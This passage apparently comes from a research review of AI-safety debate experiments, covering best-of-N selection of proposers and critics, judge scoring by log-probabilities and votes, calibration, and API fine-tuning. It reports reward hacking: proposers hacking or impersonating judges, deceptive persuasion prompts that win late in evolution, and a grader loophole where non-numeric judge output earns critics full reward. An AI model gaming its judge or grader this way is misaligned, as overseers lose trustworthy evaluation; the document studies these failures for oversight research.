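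This example shows why the order matters. Suppose solution A is correct, solution B is wrong, and each has two possible critiques. The judge scores A at 0.70 after one critique and 0.60 after the other, and scores B at 0.95 and 0.45. With a random critique, A averages 0.65 and B averages 0.70, so B ranks higher. A best-of-2 critic chooses the more damaging critique three times in four, which lowers A's average to 0.625 and B's to 0.575. A now ranks higher, so a best-of-2 proposer gives the correct solution 75 percent of the time, up from 25 percent with a random critique.

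The 28 questions in the main experiment were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs from miniF2F, written in Lean so that a computer can check them. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5 but at most 60 percent of attempts, which left room for improvement.

Without a critic, selection made solutions to the programming problems less accurate but raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, moving from best-of-1 to best-of-20 also made the judge more favourable as accuracy fell, so the proposer was hacking the judge.

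Adding a critic reduced the hacking. It lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on the programming problems and the proofs. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but on the proofs it led the proposer to win more often with worse solutions.

The extra rounds also let the models write more, which could by itself explain the improvement. To check, Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs. The general pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved. The samples are small, and the researchers did not test how much the results depend on the debaters' prompts.

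### What a stronger critic added

The most surprising result is that, once there was a critic, selecting its most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. Selecting the best rebuttals made no measurable difference either. The 2018 proposal relies on both debaters trying as hard as they can to win, so a critic that does just as well without this selection would undercut an important part of it.

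However, Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In a pool of 50 critiques, best-of-10 chooses one of the top five 65 percent of the time, and best-of-20 does so 88 percent of the time. As selection gets stronger, the estimate therefore depends on fewer critiques and becomes noisier, just where a benefit should be easiest to see. Some of the questions may also have been so easy that ordinary critiques already exposed most wrong solutions, leaving little for better critiques to correct.

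The comparison also gave the unselected critic an advantage it wouldn't have in an ordinary debate. The method scores a solution under a random critique by averaging the judge's scores over all 50 critiques, which removes much of the noise in any one score. According to a follow-up comment on the post, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from this averaging. Selecting the harshest critiques added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal round. A researcher who generates only one critique per solution shouldn't expect the same gain.

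Selection can help when critiques of the same solution reach different verdicts, as happened with one programming problem. In the problem, a token starts at the centre of a graph with N arms of length M and moves at random, and the program must compute the average number of moves it takes to visit every point. The proposer guessed a formula that matched the sample answer. One critique tested the formula on two arms of length 1, calculated 6 moves, and found that the formula also gave 6. The judge then gave the solution a score of 0.59. Another critique calculated 4 moves for the same case and declared the formula wrong, and the score dropped to zero.

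Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct number is 5. The first move reaches the end of one arm. Each attempt to reach the other then takes two moves and succeeds half the time, so the average total is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The critic was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong value. The judge answered with a single token and couldn't work through the case first, so a confident wrong number was as persuasive as a correct one. Selection by such a judge favours critiques that look like proof, whether or not their conclusions are true.

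On another programming problem, even the best-of-10 critic failed to find a working counterexample, and choosing from more samples made the proposer less accurate. Running Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning switched off to save money may have weakened the critics. A critic would start listing flaws before it had found one, retract several, and find a real error only after the judge had reason to distrust it. Letting the judge reason made less difference. On the programming problems, it raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little.

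### The cost of looking ahead

The tree for one question needs 50 solutions, 50 × 50 critiques and 50 × 50 × 20 rebuttals, or about 52,500 calls to the debater. Arcadia Alignment estimates that this costs roughly $500 a question at Anthropic's bulk price, plus about $3 to run the judge. At that rate, the 28 questions would cost about $14,000.

The cost grows exponentially with the number of turns because every new turn multiplies the number of branches. If the debaters sample K options at each turn, a debate of d turns needs K + K² + … + K^d calls. Giving the critic a final turn, with 20 replies to each rebuttal, would add a million calls, or another $9,500 per question at the same price per call. The real figure would be higher because later calls include longer transcripts.

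Best-of-N can use fewer calls than this. When Khan and colleagues chose one speech at a time, a three-round debate at best-of-16 needed 6 × 16 = 96 debater calls, and a fourth round would have added only 32. But this method selects each speech without checking how the opponent might answer it. For a proposer, this means choosing a solution without knowing whether a critic can break it, and debate is supposed to provide that knowledge.

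A program could also explore the tree selectively, drawing more samples from promising branches, as Go programs do with Monte Carlo tree search. This would take less compute, but the branches it explored would depend on how strongly each debater was selecting. The researcher would therefore need a new search for each combination of proposer and critic strength, while one full tree covers them all.

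A full tree costs even more with the newest closed models. With Claude Fable 5.2, which would reason on every call, the same tree would cost about $4,200 per question for output alone, assuming 2,000 tokens per call and no bulk discount.

### Whether sampling predicts training

Experiments without training differ in how much they show about what training would do. Single debates between prompted models show how the models debate before training and suggest which way the first steps of training would push them. Drawing many samples and shifting weight towards the winners gives an estimate of the path training would take from there. Rewriting prompts, or showing the model its past debates, also improves a debater over time, but through a different mechanism that may lead to different behaviour.

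Arcadia Alignment claims that a debate format can succeed in training only if it succeeds with best-of-N, although success with best-of-N doesn't guarantee success in training. If that is true, researchers can use best-of-N to rule out bad formats before paying for a training run. The claim depends on three premises.

One premise is that selection and training push a model in the same direction. There is good theoretical support for this when a single model faces a fixed scorer. If training maximises the score r while a penalty of strength β discourages divergence from the original model, the best achievable model gives each answer y a probability

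π*(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π(y) is the original probability. Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score, and best-of-n also gives more weight to higher-scoring answers. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n achieved at least as high a win rate as reinforcement learning for the same divergence. In a debate, though, the scorer isn't fixed from the proposer's point of view, because its scores also depend on a critic that is changing too. Arcadia Alignment accepts that the correspondence is less clear with two players.

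Another premise is that best-of-10 applies enough pressure to matter. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, it moved the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points and produced judge hacking in some settings. Best-of-10 uses about as many samples per question as a single training step, and training takes many steps. But Arcadia Alignment argues that one step changes the weights only slightly, whereas selection takes full effect at once. This is good evidence that sampling is strong enough to show something, but it doesn't establish that sampling can reveal what a long training run would do.

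The remaining premise is that accuracy and win rate stay related in the same way as optimisation continues. Arcadia Alignment relies on a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that best-of-N and reinforcement learning follow similar curves, but reinforcement learning goes further along them. The direction of the curve should then carry over to training, even if the final accuracy doesn't. But the direction can change, as in the example with four answers, where accuracy rises with two picks and then falls. Some of Arcadia Alignment's curves with a critic were also beginning to bend down where the experiment stopped.

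The gap between training and best-of-n can be very large. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares training that may diverge by Δ from the original model with best-of-n at n = e^Δ. For a divergence of 10, n is about 22,000, which is far too many samples to generate for every choice in a tree of debates.

Sampling also misses behaviour that the original model almost never shows. Best-of-n chooses among the n answers it draws, so it can make an answer at most n times as likely. If a model uses some trick in one reply out of a million, best-of-10 raises that to at most one in 100,000, and a researcher would need about 700,000 replies from the model for an even chance of seeing the trick once. Training can produce such behaviour gradually, since a mild version of the trick may score slightly better, become common, and then develop into a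 stronger version. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer without a critic, it came to impersonate the judge in almost every solution, which would probably have been hard to foresee from 50 samples of the untrained model.

Best-of-n also carries nothing over between questions, so a phrase that fools the judge on one problem is no more likely to appear on the next. Training changes one set of weights for all problems, so it can find a trick that works on all of them. Missing such tricks may be a serious gap, because in experiments with smaller training sets, Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect these tricks and plans to compare its results with full training runs.

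Until then, the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues allow a rough check. Sampling correctly suggested that a proposer rewarded by a weak judge would learn to hack it, and that a critic would help. But in preliminary training runs, a critic that stayed frozen while the proposer learned was no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to be trained too. The null result on critic selection would suggest the opposite.

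The two findings may still be compatible. Over many training steps, a proposer can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, while a best-of-10 proposer has little chance to. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer starts to exploit the ordinary one. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Even so, it is risky to drop part of a debate format because sampling showed no benefit from it.

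According to Google DeepMind's post on the experiments, when Kenton and colleagues trained the critic without limiting the length of critiques, it learned to hack the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Stronger selection of critiques in the sampling experiment caused no such collapse. Sampling is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a format than for showing that it is safe to train on. Judge hacking at best-of-10 is a clear warning, but its absence may only mean that the selection pressure was too low.

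### Improving the prompt instead of the answer

Prompt optimisation needs only text access to the debater. It can find a good prompt that also works on later questions, whereas best-of-n only selects an answer to the current one.

The simplest way to do this is in-context learning, in which the researcher adds examples to the prompt and the model adapts to them without any change to its weights. When Khan and colleagues tried this on their judges, a few debates labelled with the correct answer raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 percentage points but didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo. A debater could likewise read its past speeches and the verdicts on them, but learning from these would be harder because a verdict doesn't show which part of a speech persuaded the judge.

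They also had models revise their speeches after reading critiques. This made the speeches more persuasive, but less so than using the same number of calls for best-of-N. They concluded that writing a useful critique is harder for a model than recognising a good argument.

A more systematic method is to evolve the prompts. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The rationality family included "You use data to help your argument", and the deception family included "You invent data". Qwen 2.5 models used these prompts to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. In each of 20 generations, a tournament ranked the prompts, the program removed the worse half of each family, and a language model wrote variants of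 the survivors.

The tournament gave each prompt an Elo rating, the measure of playing strength used in chess. To see whether evolution helped, Reedi and colleagues also had a model write the same number of prompts in one go and tested them in the same number of debates. This is effectively best-of-N applied to strategies instead of speeches. The evolved prompts had a mean rating of 544, against 412 for the others. With a gap of that size, the stronger of two debaters would win about 68 percent of their debates.

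Another comparison kept the debates the same but selected prompts for helping the judge find the truth instead of for winning. Prompts selected for winning lost less accuracy on new questions in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and question set. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because some of the largest differences came from sets of only three questions, where one answer changes a prompt's accuracy by 33 percentage points. With 100 questions and the 32-billion-parameter model, selecting for truth had a slight advantage.

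Judges also answered correctly more often when debaters used higher-rated prompts, and in one run the correlation between rating and accuracy was 0.89. That run covered ten questions and included a family of prompts that the experimenters had deliberately kept bad. If those prompts lost debates and also led judges to wrong answers, they would raise the correlation even if rating and accuracy were only loosely related among the other prompts.

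The order in which strategies succeeded may be the more important result for debate. In the run that Reedi and colleagues show in detail, rational prompts improved fastest and led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two. A shorter experiment would have suggested that competing to win debates favours good reasoning. They therefore warn against optimising for persuasion alone.

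Evolved prompts can thus reveal judge-hacking strategies that win across many questions, which best-of-n misses. These strategies are easy to inspect because they are written out in words. But if a closed model refuses to invent data, researchers can't use it to test how well invented data would work on the judge.

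## Scoring by the judge: repeated votes and log-probabilities

Choosing the best of many speeches requires a score that separates them, and a verdict alone often doesn't provide one. If a judge accepts 30 of 50 solutions, its verdicts don't distinguish among those 30, although it may have been nearly certain about some and close to rejecting others. Elasky and colleagues could use verdicts alone because they measured how often a judge was right over many solutions. Choosing between answers to the same question requires a measure of how convinced the judge was by each.

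Training can use single verdicts, whereas selection among a few dozen candidates can fail without a finer score. The simple training rule multiplies each speech's gradient by its score. If the judge would accept a speech 75 percent of the time, a single verdict of one or zero therefore produces the same update, on average, as a score of 0.75. The verdict adds noise, which averages out over many speeches, so a finer score mostly reduces the number of debates that training needs.

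### The probability of one word

The most direct way to get a fine score is to read it from the judge's log-probabilities. Arcadia Alignment told its judge to answer "yes" if the solution was correct and "no" if it wasn't, with no other text. The program then read the probabilities of both words and computed

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the log-probabilities are −0.36 for "yes" and −1.39 for "no", the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.25. The remaining 0.05 is spread over other tokens, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the two, 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. Dividing by the sum keeps the score from falling just because the judge is more likely to start its answer in the wrong format.

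A single call gives this number without sampling noise, so a solution at 0.76 reliably ranks above one at 0.74. The formula needs the probabilities of both words, but some interfaces return only the probability of the word the judge wrote. If the judge wrote "yes" with probability 0.70, then "no" could have any probability from 0 to 0.30, and the score could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.

### Counting votes

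With text-only access, the researcher can ask the judge the same question k times and use the share of "yes" answers. If the judge says "yes" with probability p, the standard error of that share, which is the typical size of its error, is

√(p(1 − p)/k)

At p = 0.75, eight votes give a standard error of √(0.1875/8), or about 0.15. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 75 votes, or about nine times as many calls, because the error falls with the square root of the number of votes.

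Small numbers of votes also produce ties, since five votes allow only six possible scores. Arcadia Alignment chose log-probabilities partly because many solutions might tie at five out of five. The last column of the table assumes 50 solutions, each of which the judge would accept 90 percent of the time.

| Votes per solution | Standard error at p = 0.75 | Judge calls for 50 solutions | Solutions expected to get a perfect score |
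|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 50 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 250 | 30 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 400 | 22 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 6 |
| 75 | 0.05 | 3,750 | fewer than 1 |

With only a few votes per solution, the best solution can tie with worse ones. Suppose the judge would accept one solution 95 percent of the time and each of the other 49 only 70 percent of the time. With eight votes each, the best solution has a 66 percent chance of a perfect score, but on average almost three of the others also get one. A program that picks at random among the highest scorers finds the best solution only about 22 percent of the time. It would always find the best solution with log-probabilities, and almost always with 75 votes each.

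In the same example, the winning solution nearly always scores 1.0, although the judge would accept it only about 75 percent of the time if asked again. The score is too high because choosing the top scorer favours solutions that got lucky votes, so a researcher who wants to report the winner's score should collect new votes on it after choosing it.

Noise in the judge's votes matters less when the score is an average over many debates. If a solution has 50 critiques and the judge votes once on each, the standard error of the average is at most √(0.25/50), or about 0.07. But averaging over critiques doesn't help a critic that selects the most damaging one, because a critique may get the lowest score by chance.

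Voting works only if the judge's answers vary. At temperature 0 the judge gives nearly the same verdict every time, so eight votes contain little more information than one. The fixed default temperature on many new closed models therefore doesn't prevent voting, and neither does the fact that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom sampling settings (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*).

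Another sampling setting, top-p, slightly distorts the votes. Anthropic fixes it at 0.99 for Claude 4.7 and later models, which drops the least likely tokens once the others account for 99 percent of the probability. If a judge that answers in one word gives "yes" a probability of 0.995, it will never answer "no", so repeated votes can't distinguish it from a judge that gives "yes" a probability of 1.

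### Judges that reason before the verdict

A serious drawback of the one-word method is that the judge can't write out any reasoning before it answers. Arcadia Alignment's prompt told the judge to consider edge cases and to "reason about correctness yourself", but also to output only one word, so the judge had to do all of this in the computation behind a single token. Judges in real debate training would probably reason at length, and Arcadia Alignment lists this difference as a limitation.

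Letting the judge reason and then reading the log-probability of its verdict doesn't solve the problem. The verdict now depends on which reasoning the judge happened to write. If z stands for a piece of reasoning, the judge's overall probability of accepting a solution is

P(yes) = Σ P(z) · P(yes | z)

where the sum runs over everything the judge might write. Suppose the judge notices a possible flaw in one attempt out of four. Its probability of saying "yes" is 0.02 after noticing the flaw and 0.98 otherwise, so the overall probability is 0.74. A single reading will be either 0.02 or 0.98, because by the time the judge reaches its verdict the reasoning has already settled it.

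When the judge reasons before answering, the researcher must sample the reasoning several times, as with votes. In this example, averaging the log-probability scores from eight attempts gives a standard error of 0.147, compared with 0.155 for counting eight votes. Access to log-probabilities therefore helps much less with a reasoning judge than with one that answers immediately.

Arcadia Alignment tested a reasoning judge on its ten main programming problems, scoring debates by the share of "yes" answers in eight attempts instead of by log-probability. Accuracy without a critic was higher, but little else changed, and selecting harsher critiques or better rebuttals still made no clear difference.

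Arcadia Alignment's explanation is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the critiques and rebuttals, is stronger than the judge, so its arguments gave the judge more useful information than the judge's own reasoning could. This is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. The judge gained room to reason, and its scores became noisier.

The noise should have been worst without a critic, because only eight votes determined each solution's score and many of the 50 solutions must have tied. Accuracy rose anyway, so the reasoning probably helped more than the noise hurt. With 50 unselected critiques per solution, each score averages 400 votes, so the noise is small and the lack of improvement supports Arcadia Alignment's explanation. The result for selected critiques is harder to interpret, because noisy scores make the most damaging critique harder to identify and could hide a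 real benefit. Ten problems are also too few to detect a modest change.

The number of judge calls also limits repeated voting. A full tree with rebuttals contains 50,000 complete debates, so eight votes on each would take 400,000 judge calls, each with its own reasoning. The log-probability method needs 50,000 calls that each return a single token.

### Stated confidence and calibration

A researcher can also ask the judge to state its confidence, for example as a chance out of 100 that the solution is correct. This needs only text output and one call, and the judge can reason before it gives the number. It is the cheapest way to get a graded score from a closed reasoning model.

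The judge's stated confidence may not match how it behaves. A judge could write "90" in every reply and still accept the same solution in only six attempts out of ten. Ties can also return if the judge tends to give round numbers such as 80 and 90. Asking several times and averaging the answers reduces ties, but then stated confidence takes as many calls to the judge as voting.

All three methods measure the judge's opinion, and a judge can be consistently wrong. If it makes the same arithmetic mistake on every attempt, its votes will be unanimous, and its log-probabilities and stated confidence may be just as extreme. The researcher has to compare the scores with known answers to learn how far to trust them.

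Scores are calibrated if they match how often the judge turns out to be right. Among solutions with a score of about 80 percent, about 80 percent should be correct. The usual check sorts solutions into groups with similar scores and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / n) · |average score in group g − share correct in group g|

where n_g is the number of solutions in the group and n is the total. If a group has an average score of 0.80 but only 65 percent of its solutions are correct, its gap is 0.15. Another common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each score and the truth, counted as one for a correct solution and zero for a wrong one. A score of 0.80 costs 0.04 if the solution is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong.

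Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful. In Carro and colleagues' study, the most confident participants were right less often than their ratings implied, but more often than the other participants.

A judge can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for selection, for example if it gives every solution a score of 0.60 and 60 percent of them are correct. Best-of-N on a single list depends only on the order of the scores, so adjusting the scores without changing their order doesn't change the selected answer.

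Calibration becomes more important when the program averages scores over several critiques. Suppose solution A scores 0.6 after each of its two critiques, while solution B scores 0.9 after one and 0.2 after the other. The program selects A, which has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.55. If the judge gave the square of each score instead, it would still rank the four debates in the same order, but the program would select B, with an average of 0.425 against 0.36.

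Comparing the calibration of the three methods is difficult because vote shares contain sampling noise, which can make a calibrated judge look overconfident when there are too few votes. For example, a judge that accepts every solution with probability 0.75 is perfectly calibrated on a set where 75 percent of the solutions are correct. With eight votes per solution, though, about 10 percent of the solutions are accepted in all eight votes, and only 75 percent of those are correct.

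There is no reason to expect one method to be best calibrated for every judge. Researchers should compare the available methods on the same debates, using questions with known answers and speeches as persuasive as those the judge will later score. A judge well calibrated on ordinary speeches can become overconfident on speeches selected to win, since selection favours speeches that mislead the judge as well as speeches for correct answers. Some researchers train judges to be calibrated, which requires more access than any method here.

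### Measuring the reward for honesty

Probabilities also make it possible to measure what debate is supposed to provide, a higher reward for telling the truth than for lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed the agent score difference for this purpose. The experimenters run the same question twice, once with a model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. The measure is

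ASD = log p_true − log p_false

where each p is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model was defending. If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The model has some incentive to tell the truth, although it would usually get away with lying.

The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to one. But if identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same two sides whichever one the experimenters are scoring, so p_false is 1 − p_true and the measure is equivalent to the judge's own score.

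The measure also detects a judge that accepts whatever it is told, which judge accuracy can miss in open consultancy. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school maths problems, it picked the correct one more than 90 percent of the time, so a judge that always agreed would be right just as often. That judge's agent score difference would be log 1 − log 1, or zero, because it would assign probability 1 to whichever answer was defended, correct or not.

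Bare verdicts lose this information. On a question with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the judge's more likely verdict is to believe the model in both runs, so the difference would appear to be zero. Vote shares cause another problem for the logarithm, because a debater that gets no votes has a score of minus infinity. In practice, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer a version based on the Brier score:

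ASD = −[(p_true − 1)² + p_false²] + [p_true² + (p_false − 1)²]

This simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false), or 0.4 in the example. Vote shares are right on average, so researchers with text-only access can put them into this simpler form and get the right difference on average. With eight votes in each run, the standard error for one question would be 0.45, larger than the difference. Averaged over 100 such questions, it would fall to about 0.045.

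They tried the measure on 100 school maths problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and other models of that period as debaters, some of which had a calculator. Debate rewarded honesty more than any other method they tested. Consultancy did worse than rewarding the model for agreeing with the judge's unaided answer, apparently because talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. More persuasive models also had a larger incentive to be honest in debate, but not in consultancy.

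The experiment was small, and half-hearted lying by the prompted debaters would make the reward for honesty look larger than it is.

### Which closed models return log-probabilities

By late 2026, the strongest closed models no longer supported the one-word method, or never had. OpenAI returns log-probabilities for GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra only when reasoning is off. Its guide to reasoning models says that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn reasoning off, so under the same rule they can't return log-probabilities.

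| Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No, if the GPT-6 rule still applies |
| Claude, through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Gemini 3 series | No longer returned |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen | Unclear |

Even where OpenAI permits log-probabilities, a researcher should test the exact request before planning an experiment around it. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tried several GPT-5 models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token. Requests to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed when users asked for two or more alternatives, and the yes/no formula needs at least two. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, but requests to GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

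The format of the verdict can also affect whether log-probabilities are available. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* requested them to measure confidence in classification labels, but both models returned an empty list whenever the user also enforced a fixed output format. To get log-probabilities from a judge on those models, a debate would have had to let it answer in plain text.

Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log-probabilities. It returns an empty field instead of an error, so a program that doesn't check for this could treat missing scores as real ones.

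Google offered log-probabilities and later withdrew them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, as a way to see the model's likely alternatives. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* later reported that the feature had stopped working overnight on Gemini 2.5. One said that access had come and gone for almost a year and was sometimes available only through Vertex AI.

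The same thing happened with preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, according to users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. Later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

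Google Cloud's announcements of the Gemini 4 models Neon and Hydrogen list their interfaces and reasoning levels but don't mention log-probabilities. Both models reject requests for minimal reasoning. Even if they return log-probabilities, the probability of a verdict would likely depend on the reasoning before it.

Providers have explained little about why they restrict access to log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked about their absence from Google's newer interface, and the reply was that Google had simplified the interface to return one best answer. Protection against copying is another possible motive, though this is an inference and the reply did not mention it. A competitor training a model to imitate a closed one learns more from the probabilities of several words than from the single word returned.

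An open-weight judge avoids these restrictions. Arcadia Alignment used three open-weight judges (Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B) for debates between models that included the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Debate experiments usually need a judge weaker than the debaters anyway, so using an open-weight one often has little downside.

But the scores describe only the judge that produced them, so a researcher who wants to know how a closed judge would rule still has to collect votes or stated confidence from it. An open-weight judge could first narrow 50 solutions to five, so that 75 votes on each would take 375 calls to the closed judge instead of 3,750. However, the open-weight judge might discard a wrong solution that would have fooled the closed one, and a test for judge hacking is meant to find such solutions.

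## Fine-tuning through an API: training judges and debaters on a provider's servers

Customers can use a fine-tuning API to change a model's weights, which they cannot do by prompting, sampling or scoring. How much of debate training they can do this way depends on what the provider lets them supply.

### Four kinds of fine-tuning service

In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies prompts with example answers, and training makes those answers more likely. This suits a judge, whose prompts are debate transcripts and whose answers are correct verdicts. A debater trained this way can only learn to imitate example speeches. To create those examples, the researcher can have the debater write several speeches and keep the one the judge scores highest. Training on the selected speeches makes the debater more likely to produce the kind of speech that best-of-N sampling would choose.

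The effect compounds if the researcher repeats the process. If a model learned to reproduce its own best-of-8 answers exactly, the best of eight new answers would match best-of-64 from the original model, and another round of training and sampling would match best-of-512. The three rounds of sampling would take 24 samples per question instead of 512. Real models imitate less exactly, and the calculation assumes that the judge and the opponent stay the same.

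Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Training reduces the loss

−log σ(β [log(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. For a debater, the pair can be two speeches for the same side, one of which did better with the judge. The model therefore learns from losing speeches as well as winning ones, but only from speeches that existed before the job began.

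In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores responses. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service samples several responses to each prompt, grades them, and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A debater trained this way learns from speeches it writes during the job, so it can discover arguments that were not in anyone's data.

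Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lets the customer's own program control when the service samples text, computes gradients and updates the weights. Tinker trains only open-weight models, and the customer can download the trained weights.

| Service | The customer supplies | Judge | Debater against a fixed opponent | Both sides by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Example answers | Yes | By copying winning speeches | Only in rounds, with a new job each time |
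| DPO | Preferred and rejected answers | Yes | Yes, from speeches written beforehand | Only in rounds, with a new job each time |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Prompts and a grader | Yes | Yes, with limits on who speaks when | Only roughly, by alternating jobs |
| Tinker | A training program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A judge trained through an API

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a closed-weight judge and open-weight debaters. Two debaters defended assigned answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's API on human judgments of earlier debates and consultancies.

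The judge was trained because ordinary GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities and sided with the consultant 72 percent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Training reduced both problems. In an earlier version of the project with one speech per side, training raised the judge's accuracy from 69 to 74 percent and cut its Brier score from 0.29 to 0.17. The untrained judge's score was worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50 percent.

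The researchers trained the judge to write its confidence as a number, but they got better calibration from the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names. The experiment therefore needed both fine-tuning and log-probabilities on the same closed model.

Arnesen and colleagues first trained the debaters, which were copies of Llama-3-8B, to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. They then trained the debaters on pairs of their own speeches. To make the pairs, the researchers had one debater write two speeches at each of its two turns and continued the debate from both, which gave four endings. They scored each opening speech by the judge's average confidence over the two endings that followed from it. Each debate produced three pairs, one from the first turn and two from the second.

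Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by training towards the preference probability

P = σ(7(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the judge's expected confidence in the debater after each speech. Values of 0.70 and 0.60 give a target of 0.67, while 0.90 and 0.50 give 0.94, so near-ties have little influence. Models trained on such graded targets beat models trained with ordinary DPO in about 70 percent of debates. A hosted service that accepts only preferred and rejected answers would lose this advantage.

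Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the debater from 31 to 67 percent. When each version debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with those that had only imitated transcripts, even though training did not reward debaters for the judge's accuracy. This gain, measured on 433 questions, was small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but the judge got no better at telling when they were right.

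This seems to be because having an opponent kept the debaters from relying on quirks of one judge. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, and an untrained GPT-4o judge ranked them almost exactly as the trained judge did. The consultants began to repeat themselves, and their success with the trained judge carried over much less well to GPT-4o.

Most of the benefit of debate, however, came from hearing both cases, and refutation added little. Averaged over all versions of the models, the judge was right 77 percent of the time after debates and 68 percent after consultancy. It was right 75 percent of the time when it read, side by side, the speeches of two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches.

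The result is also limited evidence about supervising stronger models, for two reasons. The debaters were much smaller than their judge, and their only advantage was access to the story. The researchers also assigned the answers, so training couldn't improve the answers.

### Running a debate on a grader-based service

A grader-based service is best suited to training a critic. Each row of the training file contains a question and a solution that a proposer wrote earlier, and the prompt asks for a critique. The service samples several critiques for each row, inserts each one into a template with the question and solution, and sends the result to the judge, which acts as the grader. If the judge returns the probability that the solution is correct, the critic's reward is one minus that probability.

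Suppose four critiques of one solution lead the judge to score it 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The critic's rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, with an average of 0.35. Under the simple training rule, the last critique gets a weight of +0.35 and the first gets −0.25. These weights are the same whether or not the solution is correct.

According to OpenAI's *Graders*, a model grader's output counts as 0 if it isn't a number. Under the one-minus rule, a critique that makes the judge return something other than a number would therefore earn the full reward of 1. This should be rare because the service enforces an output format, but training tends to reinforce even rare ways of earning reward. Asking the judge for the probability that the solution is wrong, and using that as the reward, removes the problem because a failed reply then earns the critic 0.

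A proposer is harder to train this way because the critic replies to a solution that doesn't exist until the job is running, so the researcher can't put the critique in the training file. A model grader makes a single call, so it would have to both write the critique and judge it, leaving the debate without a separate opponent.

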